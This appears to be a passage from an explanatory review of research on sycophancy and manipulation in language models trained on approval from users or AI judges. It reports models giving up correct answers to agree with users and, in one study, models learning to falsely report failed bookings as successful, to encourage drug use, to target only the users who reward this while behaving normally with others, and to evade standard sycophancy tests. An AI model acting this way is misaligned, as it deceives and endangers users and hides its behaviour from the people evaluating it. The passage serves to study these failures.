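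Flattery can arise without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. They chose values such as supportiveness and empathy that seemed likely to make the judge favour flattery. Instructions that emphasised these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points without any training.

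Users seem to penalise an assistant that keeps to its answers when challenged. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested whether it kept to correct answers when a simulated user challenged them. Its accuracy was 81.9% when told to prioritise accuracy, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to prioritise agreement. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so more flattery doesn't necessarily earn more approval. The study doesn't test whether early flattery raises the ratings of later answers, as in the example at the start of this section.

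In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. A small language model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, and to encourage drug use when users responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else.

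In one test, the assistant could persuade an undecided user to try something harmful, such as smoking. The user then had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to persuade the user, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to an agent changing a person's state to get better feedback. But the researchers had built the good experience into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic.

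Attempts to prevent the manipulation only partly worked. Harmful behaviour persisted even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, so a developer may need to read the highly rated training conversations to find the problem.
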